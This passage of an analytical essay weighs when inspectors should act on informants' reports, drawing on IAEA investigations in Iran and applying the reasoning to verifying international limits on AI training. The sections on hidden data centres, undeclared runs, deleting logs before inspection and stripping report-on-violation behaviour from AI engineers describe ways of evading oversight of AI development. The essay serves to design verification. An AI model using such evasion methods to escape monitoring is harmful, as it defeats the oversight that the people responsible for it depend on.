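A written request for clarification requires almost no resources and makes no public accusation. If it has only a 10% chance of exposing a violation, with C = 0.1 and F = 0.4, the threshold falls to about 5%, so even the hostile source's report would justify sending one.

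The drawback is that the letter warns the state. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) says that Iran hastily razed part of a former explosives site, which the IAEA calls Marivan, after the agency first asked to visit in 2019. If a warning halves the chance that a later inspection succeeds, the expected gain from visiting the 38% site drops from 22.8 to 11.4. It seems better to ask first when the report is weak, and to ask on arrival when it is strong, if the rules allow that.

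Inspectors can use satellite images without alerting the inspected state, and the images can turn a vague worry into a specific question. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The agency asked for access on that basis (IAEA, 2026). The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

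A state can also offer a voluntary visit, which lets it cooperate without admitting that it has to, but it then sets the terms. According to a reader's comment under the Arms Control Law post, Iran set two conditions in 2013 for a visit to Parchin, the military site where the IAEA suspected explosives tests. Iran wanted to see the evidence first, and it wanted the visit to be the agency's last demand. Inspectors who accepted the second condition would be promising to ignore anything they learned later.

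### Complaints compared with targets and lotteries

Domestic regulators decide whether to inspect thousands of times a year. Under American law, a worker can request a safety inspection in writing, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must inspect if it finds reasonable grounds for the complaint. This is close to giving the informant standing. OSHA also selects workplaces by their injury records and has sometimes chosen among them at random.

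The lotteries make it possible to measure the effect of a visit. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen to inspect with similar ones that it could have chosen but did not. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

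Targeted inspections can prevent more harm than random ones. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a federal programme in which each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit.

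Neither study measures how often a complaint leads inspectors to a real hazard, so neither shows whether complaints work better than either method. The studies do set a standard that complaints would have to beat. Injury records may already identify most dangerous workplaces, in which case a complaint adds little. But a secret weapons plant has no such records, and a report may be the only thing that distinguishes it from thousands of other buildings.

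Success rates would also be hard to compare. An inspector with a complaint knows which machine to look at, so complaints may raise d as well as p. And a workplace where people are afraid to complain could be worse than one with a complaint every month.

An inspectorate that relied only on reports would never find out how many violations it was missing. Visiting some sites at random would help it estimate how common violations are. But if only one site in a thousand hides a violation, 100 random visits would probably find none, so random visits work better for common offences than for secret bomb programmes.

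### Flooding inspectors with false reports

Portnoy and Rotblat both feared that a cheating state would bury true reports under false ones. In the earlier example, 60 of 158 reports were true. If someone adds 400 invented reports that officials cannot tell from the others, 60 of 558, or just under 11%, are true. By the rule above, inspectors should then visit none of the sites, so the invented reports would protect the cheating state without using up any inspections.

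Inspectors could ignore the rule and visit all 558 sites, but at 50 visits a year this would take about 11 years. A violator who expected a visit in year nine could plan around it.

A quick check before each visit can greatly raise the share of inspected reports that are true. Suppose analysts compare each report with old satellite pictures and other records, and this eliminates 95% of the false reports but also, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. About 79 reports remain, of which 54, or about 68%, are true. Losing six true reports is a real loss, but a much smaller one than giving up on all 60. The check has to test something that is hard to fake. The chemical treaty's filter on abusive requests would not help with this many reports, since it applies to requests from governments.

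A violator could report its own site while the site was still empty, welcome the inspectors, publicise the clean result, and move the equipment in afterwards. The next report about the same address would look like a repeat of a claim that inspectors had already disproved. Nobody seems to have caught a state doing this, but it would take little effort to try, and the possibility is a reason to put a date on every clean result.

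### Who has to prove what

It seems fair that whoever accuses a state should have to produce enough evidence to justify an inspection. Once inspectors find something, much of the burden of proof moves to the state, because it has promised to account for its nuclear material.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate fully over undeclared material was itself non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that any had. Iran replied that no IAEA report had found diversion, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. The Board's finding and Iran's reply are compatible, but much of the public argument consists of each side repeating its own claim.

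The IAEA mainly wanted Iran to explain where certain containers had gone and why there were uranium particles at particular addresses. A government that had handled the containers ought to be able to answer at least the first question. Both questions were narrower than whether Iran had undeclared uranium anywhere. Iran's supporters have a point when they say it could not prove that it had none, because even if it opened every building in the country, a sceptic could still say that someone had moved the uranium the night before.

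Critics complained that the IAEA hid its evidence about Parchin. But the agency says in its February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, that in this later investigation it gave Iran the detailed information behind its questions.

Sometimes a state does not know where the material inspectors find came from. Space War reported that inspectors in Syria found particles of processed uranium, and that the authorities who had replaced Bashar al-Assad said they had no information that might explain them. This is believable, because they had just overthrown the government responsible. Iran said in 2023 that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find the origin of the particles found there. That is harder to believe, because the same state had been in charge throughout, although records do get lost in twenty years.

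When a state fails to answer a question, inspectors should consider how often an innocent state would also fail to answer it. Most innocent states could say who rented a warehouse, but far fewer could trace a speck of dust, so silence about the warehouse is stronger evidence of a violation. Inspectors need to give silence some weight because violators would otherwise always stay silent, but treating it as proof of guilt would put innocent states with bad archives in serious trouble.

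### Inside the site

An inspector who is admitted to a site may still see very little. Under managed access, the chemical treaty allows a state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. The state can also ask inspectors to pick a number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all.

Picking rooms at random protects most of the site's secrets, but it lowers d. If the forbidden work occupies one room out of 50 and inspectors may choose ten, they have a 20% chance of picking it. If the work occupies five rooms, they have a 69% chance of picking at least one. These figures assume that nobody can move anything after the inspectors choose.

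Parchin eventually became a test of managed access. In September 2015 Iranian staff took samples there under the IAEA's monitoring, and the agency vouched for the process. In December it reported two particles that seemed to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material at the site. Iran had rebuilt parts of the site in the years before the sampling. It is hard to say whether inspectors working freely would have found more, since the rebuilding may have affected the results more than who took the samples.

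Delay harms some kinds of evidence more than others. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed at most 24 days before inspectors could enter a suspected site. Kelsey Davenport, of the Arms Control Association, writes that the negotiators had tested this limit to make sure Iran could not remove the evidence of nuclear material in that time. Uranium dust tends to survive, but a warehouse can be emptied in an afternoon, and deleted computer files may leave no trace.

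Inspectors also lose an advantage if the state knows their questions in advance, because officials can prepare answers. Albright and colleagues say the IAEA obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired the agency's confidential documents, including questions for upcoming inspections.

Finding something suspicious may not settle the matter either, because much of the equipment has an innocent use. Radioactivity can also have an innocent source. The Arms Control Association pointed out in 2019 that states must declare uranium and plutonium but not materials such as cobalt and radium, which hospitals and industry use.

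The best way to test an innocent explanation is to ask what else would be true if it were correct. Iran suggested that one warehouse might have held old equipment from its uranium mine. That could explain some natural uranium, but not the enriched uranium particles that inspectors also found, which contained uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors and hardly exists in nature.

### Turquzabad

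The claim about the warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, came from a government, so it was not an outside report in the sense used here. Israeli agents stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents early in 2018, and on 27 September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly about a second site nearby.

*Prime Minister Netanyahu's Speech at the United Nations General Assembly (Excerpts)* (2018) contains details that anyone could check. Netanyahu named the street and said the warehouse was 100 metres from a rug-cleaning business. He said it held at least 15 shipping containers, and that Iran had removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material in August and scattered it around Tehran. He also predicted that satellite images would show people cleaning up. His figure of "as much as 300 tons" of equipment and material was only the most that 15 containers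 could carry.

Netanyahu said that Israel had already told the IAEA and that the agency had done nothing. According to Davenport, the IAEA began asking Iran about the site in January 2019. The IAEA says it took samples in February, although press reports at the time put the visit in March or April. It could take them because Iran was provisionally applying the Additional Protocol, which allows complementary access. Iran did so from January 2016 to February 2021.

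By then the site had changed. The agency's satellite images showed scraping and landscaping from early November 2018, about five weeks after the speech. Netanyahu's speech may have sped up this work, but he had said that the clearing was already under way, so we can't tell from the images how much difference the speech made.

Iran said the site was a carpet-cleaning facility. When news of the visit came out, Iranian state television's *IAEA visits Iran site which exposed Netanyahu's lie* (Press TV, 2019) treated the inspection as proof that Netanyahu's claim was false. That was premature because, according to VOA, diplomats had told reporters that the sample results would not be ready until June.

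The samples contained processed uranium, as the IAEA told its Board in November 2019. Its later reports describe natural, slightly depleted and low-enriched uranium. Iran's atomic energy organisation said that particles could "fly anywhere", and its foreign ministry accused Israel of setting a trap. The uranium could have been planted, as any physical evidence can be. But the IAEA also has satellite images of containers coming and going from 2010 to 2018, which would be much harder to fake.

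The agency concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. Iran dismantled some of them at the warehouse. The agency thinks others were moved intact to an unknown place in 2018, while Iran says it dismantled them all. In August 2023 Iran said it would explain where the remains were, but it had not done so by February 2025.

Netanyahu was right about the address and the storage. Nobody has publicly confirmed the 15 kilograms or the scattering. He also claimed that Iran kept the equipment because it planned to build a bomb later, but the samples can't show why Iran kept it. Davenport wrote in late 2019 that most specialists thought the warehouse held leftovers from a programme Iran had abandoned in 2003, and that there was no sign of current work there.

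The IAEA investigated three other places at the same time and came to think all four were connected. The table is based on the agency's February 2025 report and the analysis by Albright and colleagues.

| Place | What the IAEA thinks happened there | What Iran did to the site | What inspectors found | The IAEA's position in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavizan-Shian | Drilling and processing of uranium metal, 2003 | Razed it in 2003–2004 | No useful evidence left by 2004 | No longer outstanding |
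| Varamin | Pilot plant for uranium processing, 1999–2003 | Demolished most buildings in 2004 | Processed uranium, August 2020 | Unexplained |
| Marivan | Explosive tests, 2003 | Razed part of it after the IAEA asked to visit | Uranium particles, August 2020 | No longer outstanding |
| Turquzabad | Storage, 2009–2018 | Removed containers, then scraped the ground | Several types of uranium, February 2019 | Unexplained |

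Varamin is the best evidence that traces survive demolition, since inspectors found uranium there some 16 years later. Lavizan-Shian shows that inspectors cannot count on this. The Iranian exile group had named that site in 2003, and Albright's institute published satellite pictures of the razing. Albright and colleagues say that the IAEA used the pictures to ask for access and got it in June 2004, but that Iran refused to let inspectors examine the rubble it had taken away.

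The agency can declare a question "no longer outstanding" without finding the state innocent. At Marivan, Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium in 2023, and the agency stopped asking about it without changing its view of the explosive tests. At Lavizan-Shian, the agency stopped in 2022 because it thought further effort was unlikely to produce results. Stopping at that point seems a reasonable use of inspectors' time, but it also means a state can end an inquiry by destroying enough evidence.

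In May 2025 the agency concluded that Lavizan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear program" that ran until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Board in June that Iran had tried to sanitise the locations, which had impeded verification (UN Geneva, 2025). A few days later, the Board found Iran in non-compliance, more than six and a half years after Netanyahu's speech. The agency still could not say whether Iran had used up the missing material, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it hidden.

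Iran responded to the finding the same day by announcing a third enrichment plant. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States soon joined the attack. A new war began on 28 February 2026.

The Board took another 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council. In June 2026 it noted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had done nothing in a year to remedy its non-compliance. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, for the first such referral in 20 years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure.

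A newer dispute has largely overtaken the old one. Before the attacks in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Iran had *declared* this material, but inspectors have been unable to check it since the attacks. They visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but none of the bombed sites. In November the agency suggested "incremental steps" towards their return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister refused access until Iran's conditions are met and the war is over for good. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports him saying that the agency probably wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked. While Iran refuses access, nobody is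 likely to learn what became of the containers from Turquzabad.

A change of government may finally settle such a question. Assad's government refused inspections after Israel bombed an undeclared Syrian reactor in 2007, and its successors have now declared nuclear material they found, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*.

### What a clean result proves

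Suppose inspectors visit the 38% site and find nothing. If they had a 60% chance of finding a violation, they also had a 40% chance of missing it. The probability of a violation is now

(0.38 × 0.4) / (0.38 × 0.4 + 0.62) ≈ 20%

The suspicion is now about half of what it was, but still ten times the 2% base rate. To bring it back to 2%, the inspection would need about a 97% chance of finding a violation if one existed. Few inspections of a large site are that reliable, especially after a week's delay.

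At 20%, the site is still above the 11% threshold, so under the rule inspectors should go back. A second clean visit would lower the probability to about 9%, and inspectors could stop. But this assumes that the second visit has a 60% chance of success regardless of why the first one failed. If the first failed because the state had moved everything to another town, the second will fail too, and inspectors would do better to look for the trucks used in the move.

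An accused state may be infuriated to remain under suspicion after admitting inspectors. It can reduce the suspicion further by increasing d, for example by admitting inspectors quickly and letting them take samples anywhere. When inspectors find nothing, this kind of access is better evidence of innocence than a tour.

Inspectors can do more to clear an innocent state when they find something that contradicts the report. At Djerf al-Nadaf, they found a wall where Curveball had said the trucks drove in. If a true report would contain an error that serious only 2% of the time, and a false one always would, finding the error lowers the same 38% suspicion to about 1%. A vague accusation gives inspectors no such detail to check, so an innocent state may find it harder to clear itself of a vague report than of a detailed one.

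## Reports of undeclared AI training: what could be noticed and checked

No international agreement yet requires anyone to declare AI training, and past disclosures about AI developers concern other matters. But researchers have drafted rules for such an agreement, and many of the drafts rely on insiders to report violations. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals and find that five include whistleblower protections.

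Under most of these proposals, states would list their large AI data centres and account for what the computers in them do. A state could then cheat by building a *hidden data centre*, which is on nobody's list. It could also carry out a *hidden run*, an undeclared training run inside a data centre that inspectors already know about. (If it declared a run and lied about the details, the declaration would be incorrect rather than incomplete.)

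### Who would know

Different people would notice a hidden data centre and a hidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the employees who would have information about each. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, based on published work and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer reviewed. The table uses the paper's list of employees, but what each person would probably see is inferred from their job.

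| Who | Hidden data centre | Hidden run in a declared data centre |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | The project, though perhaps not its location | The run, though perhaps not that it is undeclared |
| Officials and executives who order it | The purpose and the decision to hide it | The purpose and the decision to hide it |
| Data-centre managers and operations staff | The building and its machines | Which machines are busy, and perhaps for whom |
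| Builders and designers | The size, power supply and cooling | Nothing unusual |
| Chip and power suppliers | Quantities and delivery addresses | Nothing unusual |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Odd payments and contracts | Probably little |
| Specialists who defeat monitoring devices | That someone has something to hide | That someone has something to hide |

A hidden data centre needs many more people than a training run hidden in a known data centre, which needs hardly anyone beyond the existing staff. Most of the people needed for a hidden data centre are tradespeople and clerks with no particular loyalty to an AI project. An electrician who wires a windowless hall for several megawatts may not know what a training run is, but can tell inspectors where the hall is. In a known data centre, the machines would be busy anyway, and a technician who replaces a failed chip does not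 see what it was computing. Reports of hidden runs would therefore come mainly from researchers and their managers, who have the most to lose.

Like the technician at the enrichment plant, researchers may know everything about a run except whether their employer has declared it.

The specialists in the last row may be the easiest to find. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and that the few groups that are very good at breaking hardware know each other. Inspectors could talk to most of these researchers. A state could avoid this by training its own specialists in secret, but it would have to involve more people.

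### How many would have to keep quiet

AI companies have published lists of the people who worked on their models. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and each company decided whom to name. OpenAI's list excludes the Microsoft staff who ran the computers, and all three lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

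The earlier formula for weapons workers, 1 − (1 − q)^n, applies here too, where n is the number of people who know about a violation and q is each person's chance of reporting it. If q is 1%, 287 people, as in a project the size of GPT-4, give a 94% chance of a report, and 20 people give an 18% chance. But nobody has measured q, and several things would make the true chance of a report lower than the formula gives.

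One is compartmentalisation. Most of the 287 worked on some part of the model, such as its data or safety tests, and could have done that work without learning that the final run was undeclared. If only one in ten knew, n would be 29 and the chance of a report would fall to 25%.

Colleagues also share fears and loyalties, as weapons workers do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the workforce is frightened or fiercely loyal, with q at 0.1%, and a 50% chance that it is restless, with q at 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a report from 287 people drops from 94% to 62%. For 20 people, it drops only from 18% to 17%. Shared fears and loyalties therefore lower the chance of a report most in large projects, where the head count had made one seem most likely. A government would also choose loyal staff for a secret project, so their q would probably be well below the industry average.

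A large workforce also produces more mistaken reports. Suppose each employee of an innocent company has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a hidden run. With 287 employees, the chance of exactly one such report is 22%. If there is a real hidden run that all 287 know about, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it (q), the chance of exactly one report is only 16%, because about three people should have come forward. On these invented numbers, a single vague report from a big company is slight evidence that nothing is wrong. But if fear has cut q to 0.3%, the same report points weakly towards a violation. This reasoning applies only to reports that an innocent employee could have made. If someone supplies the dates of the run and the machines it used, those details are more useful to inspectors than the number of reports.

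Automation may matter more than any of this. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and if they come to do most of it, a secret project could manage with very few researchers. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that most AI research now needs both human experts and compute, but that once AI is good enough at the research, "only compute is needed". Baker and colleagues had already argued that some people would remain, including leaders and those who build and maintain data centres. That is true, but apart from the leaders, those people would be the least able to recognise a violation.

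Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could require companies to train their automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator would have to remove this behaviour, and whoever removed it could also report the violation, though the group of people able to do so would still be small.

### Chips without an address

Inspectors would have other ways to look for a hidden data centre, and the better those work, the less they would need informants. AI chips are expensive and come from very few manufacturers, so inspectors could start by tracing sales. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips (78%) to the company that owns them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller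 companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

A sales ledger can show who owns a chip without showing where it is. Epoch had located facilities that house only 15% of the chips. It was looking for just the largest sites, so a determined search would find more, but the gap between 78% and 15% gives some idea of how much the ledger leaves out.

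Satellite images can help identify large sites. An *H100-equivalent* is the AI computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. It therefore needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

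Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts. The evidence is thin. It comes from one open study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. An intelligence agency with better images might find smaller ones, but nobody was trying to hide the sites in the study. Koopmanschap and Barten say one cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

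Electricity records become less useful in the same way. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An inspectorate could conceivably visit all of the first group, but it could not visit all of the second, which does not include the factories and office blocks where someone might put a few racks of chips.

As sites shrink, inspectors depend more on informants to tell them which building to enter. An informant can pick out one building among 20,000, which neither a satellite nor a power company can do. But informants also become scarcer. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces of every kind, so human sources matter more in small cases mainly because other detection methods have failed. If 20 people know about a small site, the earlier formula still gives only an 18%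 chance that one of them reports it, so the absence of a report is weak evidence that no such site exists.

The problem is worse if an agreement also restricts research into better training methods. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett in which about half of the technical innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed the capacity of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could find all clusters of that size. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to detect covert projects, and he calls secret data centres the hardest problem.

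### A draft treaty

The most detailed rules for acting on a report come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. MIRI argues that building *superintelligence* (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Its draft treaty to prevent this would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. States would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility.

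*Article X* of the draft covers reports and inspections. It protects anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation to the treaty's inspectorate or a member state. It also protects their relatives and close associates. Members must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution and visa cancellation, and mistreating a whistleblower is itself a violation of the treaty. Contracts that forbid reporting violations in this way are void. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous. Every member must offer them and their families asylum or similar protection, with travel documents and help leaving safely.

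This goes well beyond the protection nuclear informants have, though unlike Rotblat's clause it creates no duty to report. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the draft, points out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from their own governments. As a precedent for asylum, it cites a 1949 American law that let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families. It also warns that refugee law may need to be amended before AI whistleblowing counts as grounds for asylum.

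The drafters left out rewards because states might see them as payments to citizens for betraying their own countries. Scher, who worked on the draft, has since suggested rewards modelled on the SEC's. Baker and colleagues propose paying only when someone can confirm the allegation independently. None of them settles who would pay when the violator is a government.

Under *Article X*, the inspectorate's own analysts can bring a whistleblower's information to the treaty's Executive Council. An engineer would therefore not need a government to take up the report, whereas a chemist writing to the OPCW does. The Council can ask for more information, drop the matter or propose a challenge inspection. A majority must approve the inspection, and the host state then has 24 hours to grant access. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it. Inspectors can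 make at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one member's territory, unless the Council votes to change the limit.

The 24 hours compare well with the 108 hours that the chemical treaty allows after inspectors land. Under the limit of twenty visits a year, inspectors would need about 28 years to work through the 558 mostly false reports in the earlier example of flooding if they all concerned one country, and about four years for the 79 that survived a quick check. The limit protects members from harassment, but it makes good screening essential.

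The voting rule is the weakest part of the draft. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and must approve inspections by consensus. A majority rule would have the same effect, since one vote out of two is not a majority. Article X does not bar the accused country from voting, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives the accused country no vote and requires a large majority to stop an inspection.

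Scher and colleagues would presumably answer that neither power would sign a treaty that let others overrule it, and they expect each to watch the other with its own intelligence services in any case. That may be realistic, but the treaty most needs to handle reports of hidden American or Chinese data centres. Scher's later paper raises the possibility of international search warrants, which a judge appointed with the host country's consent might approve. A host that had already accepted the judge would find it harder to refuse a search.

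A false report could also do more harm under this treaty than under most. The draft lets members sabotage or even bomb AI facilities as a last resort if they have "credible evidence" of a serious violation. In an emergency, a member can act at once without trying other measures first, and the Council reviews the decision afterwards. The Curveball case suggests that a government might find an asylum seeker's story credible because it already wanted to act.

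### An appointment for everyone

Asylum helps people who can leave, but some employees may be unable to send a message safely at all, because the state may have cameras in the room and may have broken into the computer. Encryption does not help if someone is filming the keyboard. For this case, Baker and colleagues propose that employees talk in person, in a building that the inspectors control.

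The secret police could have watched who entered Rotblat's walk-in offices. Baker and colleagues propose compulsory visits to avoid this problem. The company would have to send its relevant employees to the office at regular intervals, and each would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell from the visits who had said what. The office could be close to the workplace and the visits brief.

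At the office, the employee can also find out whether the work is undeclared. In one version of this check, the company loads its declarations onto a computer in a supervised room. The employee reads the parts that concern their own job, while a company representative and an inspector sit where neither can see the screen or keyboard. The inspectors take only a *hash*, a short code calculated from the files, which lets them check that these are the same declarations the company made elsewhere without reading them. An engineer who has spent a month on a training run that is missing from the declarations would then know that it is undeclared and worth reporting.

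To protect trade secrets, the two sides agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask and what employees may disclose. If inspectors press for more, the employees can tell their company.

The company could cheat by leaving people out or sending impostors. Inspectors could compare its list with published papers and social media, test whether the people it sends know what their job requires, and check whether the number of staff is normal for the work. Each impostor would also be another person who might reveal the cheating. But the scheme cannot cover everyone in the supply chain, so inspectors would have to choose whom to include. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees.

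This is probably the best available design for exposing a hidden training run. It is less useful for finding a hidden data centre, because inspectors cannot schedule visits for the staff of a site they don't know exists, though they might still reach an employee of a supplier that sold equipment to it. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that a state could restrict knowledge to a few loyal people who would all lie, and they rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear.

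*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another survey of such measures, rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible and estimates that each would take less than a year to set up. These ratings are compatible with the other survey's seemingly less optimistic view, because a reporting office can open within a year and still receive no reports.

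### Checking a report at a data centre

Suppose an engineer tells inspectors that 2,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a declared data centre have been training an undeclared model for the past three weeks. The company says that all 10,000 were answering customers' requests.

Inspectors could begin by counting the chips and comparing the total with the declaration and the manufacturer's sales records. This would show whether anyone had added or removed chips. It would not test the engineer's claim, because the 2,000 chips are where they should be and look the same whatever they have been computing.

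Inspectors who find a hidden data centre might only need to count its chips. Scher and colleagues observe that anyone standing inside a large data centre can tell at once what it is. If the agreement forbids clusters outside monitored facilities, the cluster's presence is itself a violation, and inspectors do not have to establish what the chips were for. This removes much of the dual-use problem, although inspectors still have to get into the right building while the chips are there.

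Next come the power records. Electricity meters on the servers can show roughly how many *chip-hours* a site has used, one chip-hour being one chip working for one hour. The engineer's 2,000 chips would have used about a million in three weeks, out of the five million available. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and training software commonly achieves half the theoretical maximum, so one chip-hour is worth

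0.5 × 10^15 × 3,600 = 1.8 × 10^18 operations

A million chip-hours would then come to about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice the limit in the MIRI draft. A power meter reading would be enough to disprove a claim that the 2,000 chips were idle, but the company said they were serving customers, which also uses power. The pattern of power use may help distinguish training from serving, but Baker and colleagues consider it too coarse to identify a particular forbidden run.

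The logs are more informative because they should show which jobs ran on which chips, when, and for whom. But the company writes the logs, so inspectors need a way to test them. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on computers the inspectors trust. If the results match, those pieces were probably real. Inspectors can then estimate how many chip-hours all the declared work needed and compare the total with the meters. If the customers' requests account for four million chip-hours and the meters show five million, the company needs to explain the difference.

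A gap in the accounting of computing time might have an innocent explanation. Inefficient software produces the same gap, so an honest company could fail the test. Small training runs could also fall within the margin of error. A run at the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations takes about 560,000 chip-hours, or 8% of what this site provides in a month. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips suit agreements in which a small undeclared fraction does no great harm, and that several of the technical methods still need development. A skilled operator might also disguise one kind of work as another.

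Finally, inspectors could interview staff separately about which projects they had worked on and which machines they had used, and compare the answers with the logs. They should put the same questions to enough people to hide which of them made the report, and avoid revealing details that only the engineer could have supplied. Scher suggests that a researcher's home state might oversee such interviews to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. But if that state punishes informants, staff would probably say nothing with an official in the room.

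The engineer's report makes all these checks easier. Inspectors can ask for the records of 2,000 named machines over three weeks instead of having to account for every job on 10,000 chips. The company must then either produce evidence of real customers or explain why it has none.

### Compared with uranium dust

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on traces that are hard to remove, such as the uranium particles that survived demolition at Varamin. A training run leaves files, such as the finished model, copies saved along the way, training data and logs, but no comparable trace on the chips. Someone with the right password can delete those files in minutes, so 24 hours' notice of an inspection would be more than enough time to erase them, though little time to move 10,000 chips.

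A hidden run can also finish quickly. At the rate above, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in 56 hours. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to answer it. Five days is half the time the chemical treaty allows, but still long enough for the run to finish. Inspectors will therefore usually be investigating a run that has already ended. Even if they prove it happened, copies of the model file may exist elsewhere.

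Digital evidence has the advantage that it tends to exist in several places, so a company that wipes its own logs cannot also wipe the power supplier's bills or a customer's records. Missing logs can be informative too. If the agreement requires companies to keep logs, an innocent company should nearly always have them, so their absence is stronger evidence of a violation than Iran's failure to explain the uranium particles inspectors found.

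How long companies must keep records therefore matters. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data a model processes costs on the order of 0.01% as much as processing it. They worry more about privacy, because the data may include medical files or state secrets, and they suggest that companies might keep sensitive data for only a few days. That could be enough for routine checks, but whistleblowers often hesitate for months, as Beri and Baker's cases suggest, and by then the data would be gone. Keeping a hash for several years would partly help. Inspectors could use it to check whether a file the company produced later was the original, but not to recover a deleted file.

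The finished model may be the most durable trace of undeclared training. Scher proposes testing models for abilities that their declared training does not explain. Finding such an ability would resemble finding enriched uranium in a country that has declared no enrichment. The test requires access to the model, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what abilities a given amount of training will produce. Scher treats an unexpected result as a reason to investigate further.

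Secrecy is a greater obstacle than in nuclear work. A dust sample can reveal sensitive facts about a nuclear plant, but it doesn't provide enough information to build one. An inspector who copied a company's model would have most of what the company had spent its money on. Baker and colleagues therefore want automated tests to report only a yes or a no wherever possible. They note that although a large model takes up terabytes, even a few kilobytes could reveal a valuable method. An accused company can therefore object to a full search in good faith, and inspectors will find it hard to tell its objections from those of a company with something to hide.

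### When the evidence stays ambiguous

Many investigations would end with a gap in the accounts and a plausible excuse. Baker and colleagues set out a series of steps for this situation, each harsher than the one before:

1. Ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. Investigate the suspect site or team more intensively, with more interviews and more random samples of its work.
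3. Use more intrusive methods, such as tests that report more than a yes or a no. More of the company's own staff could review its declarations, and in the end inspectors might read its code.
4. In extreme cases, demand that some or all of the suspect computers stay off during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or threaten to impose one with some probability.

Inspectors investigating an alleged hidden training run should secure the logs before they question the company, because the company can learn from their questions which records to delete.

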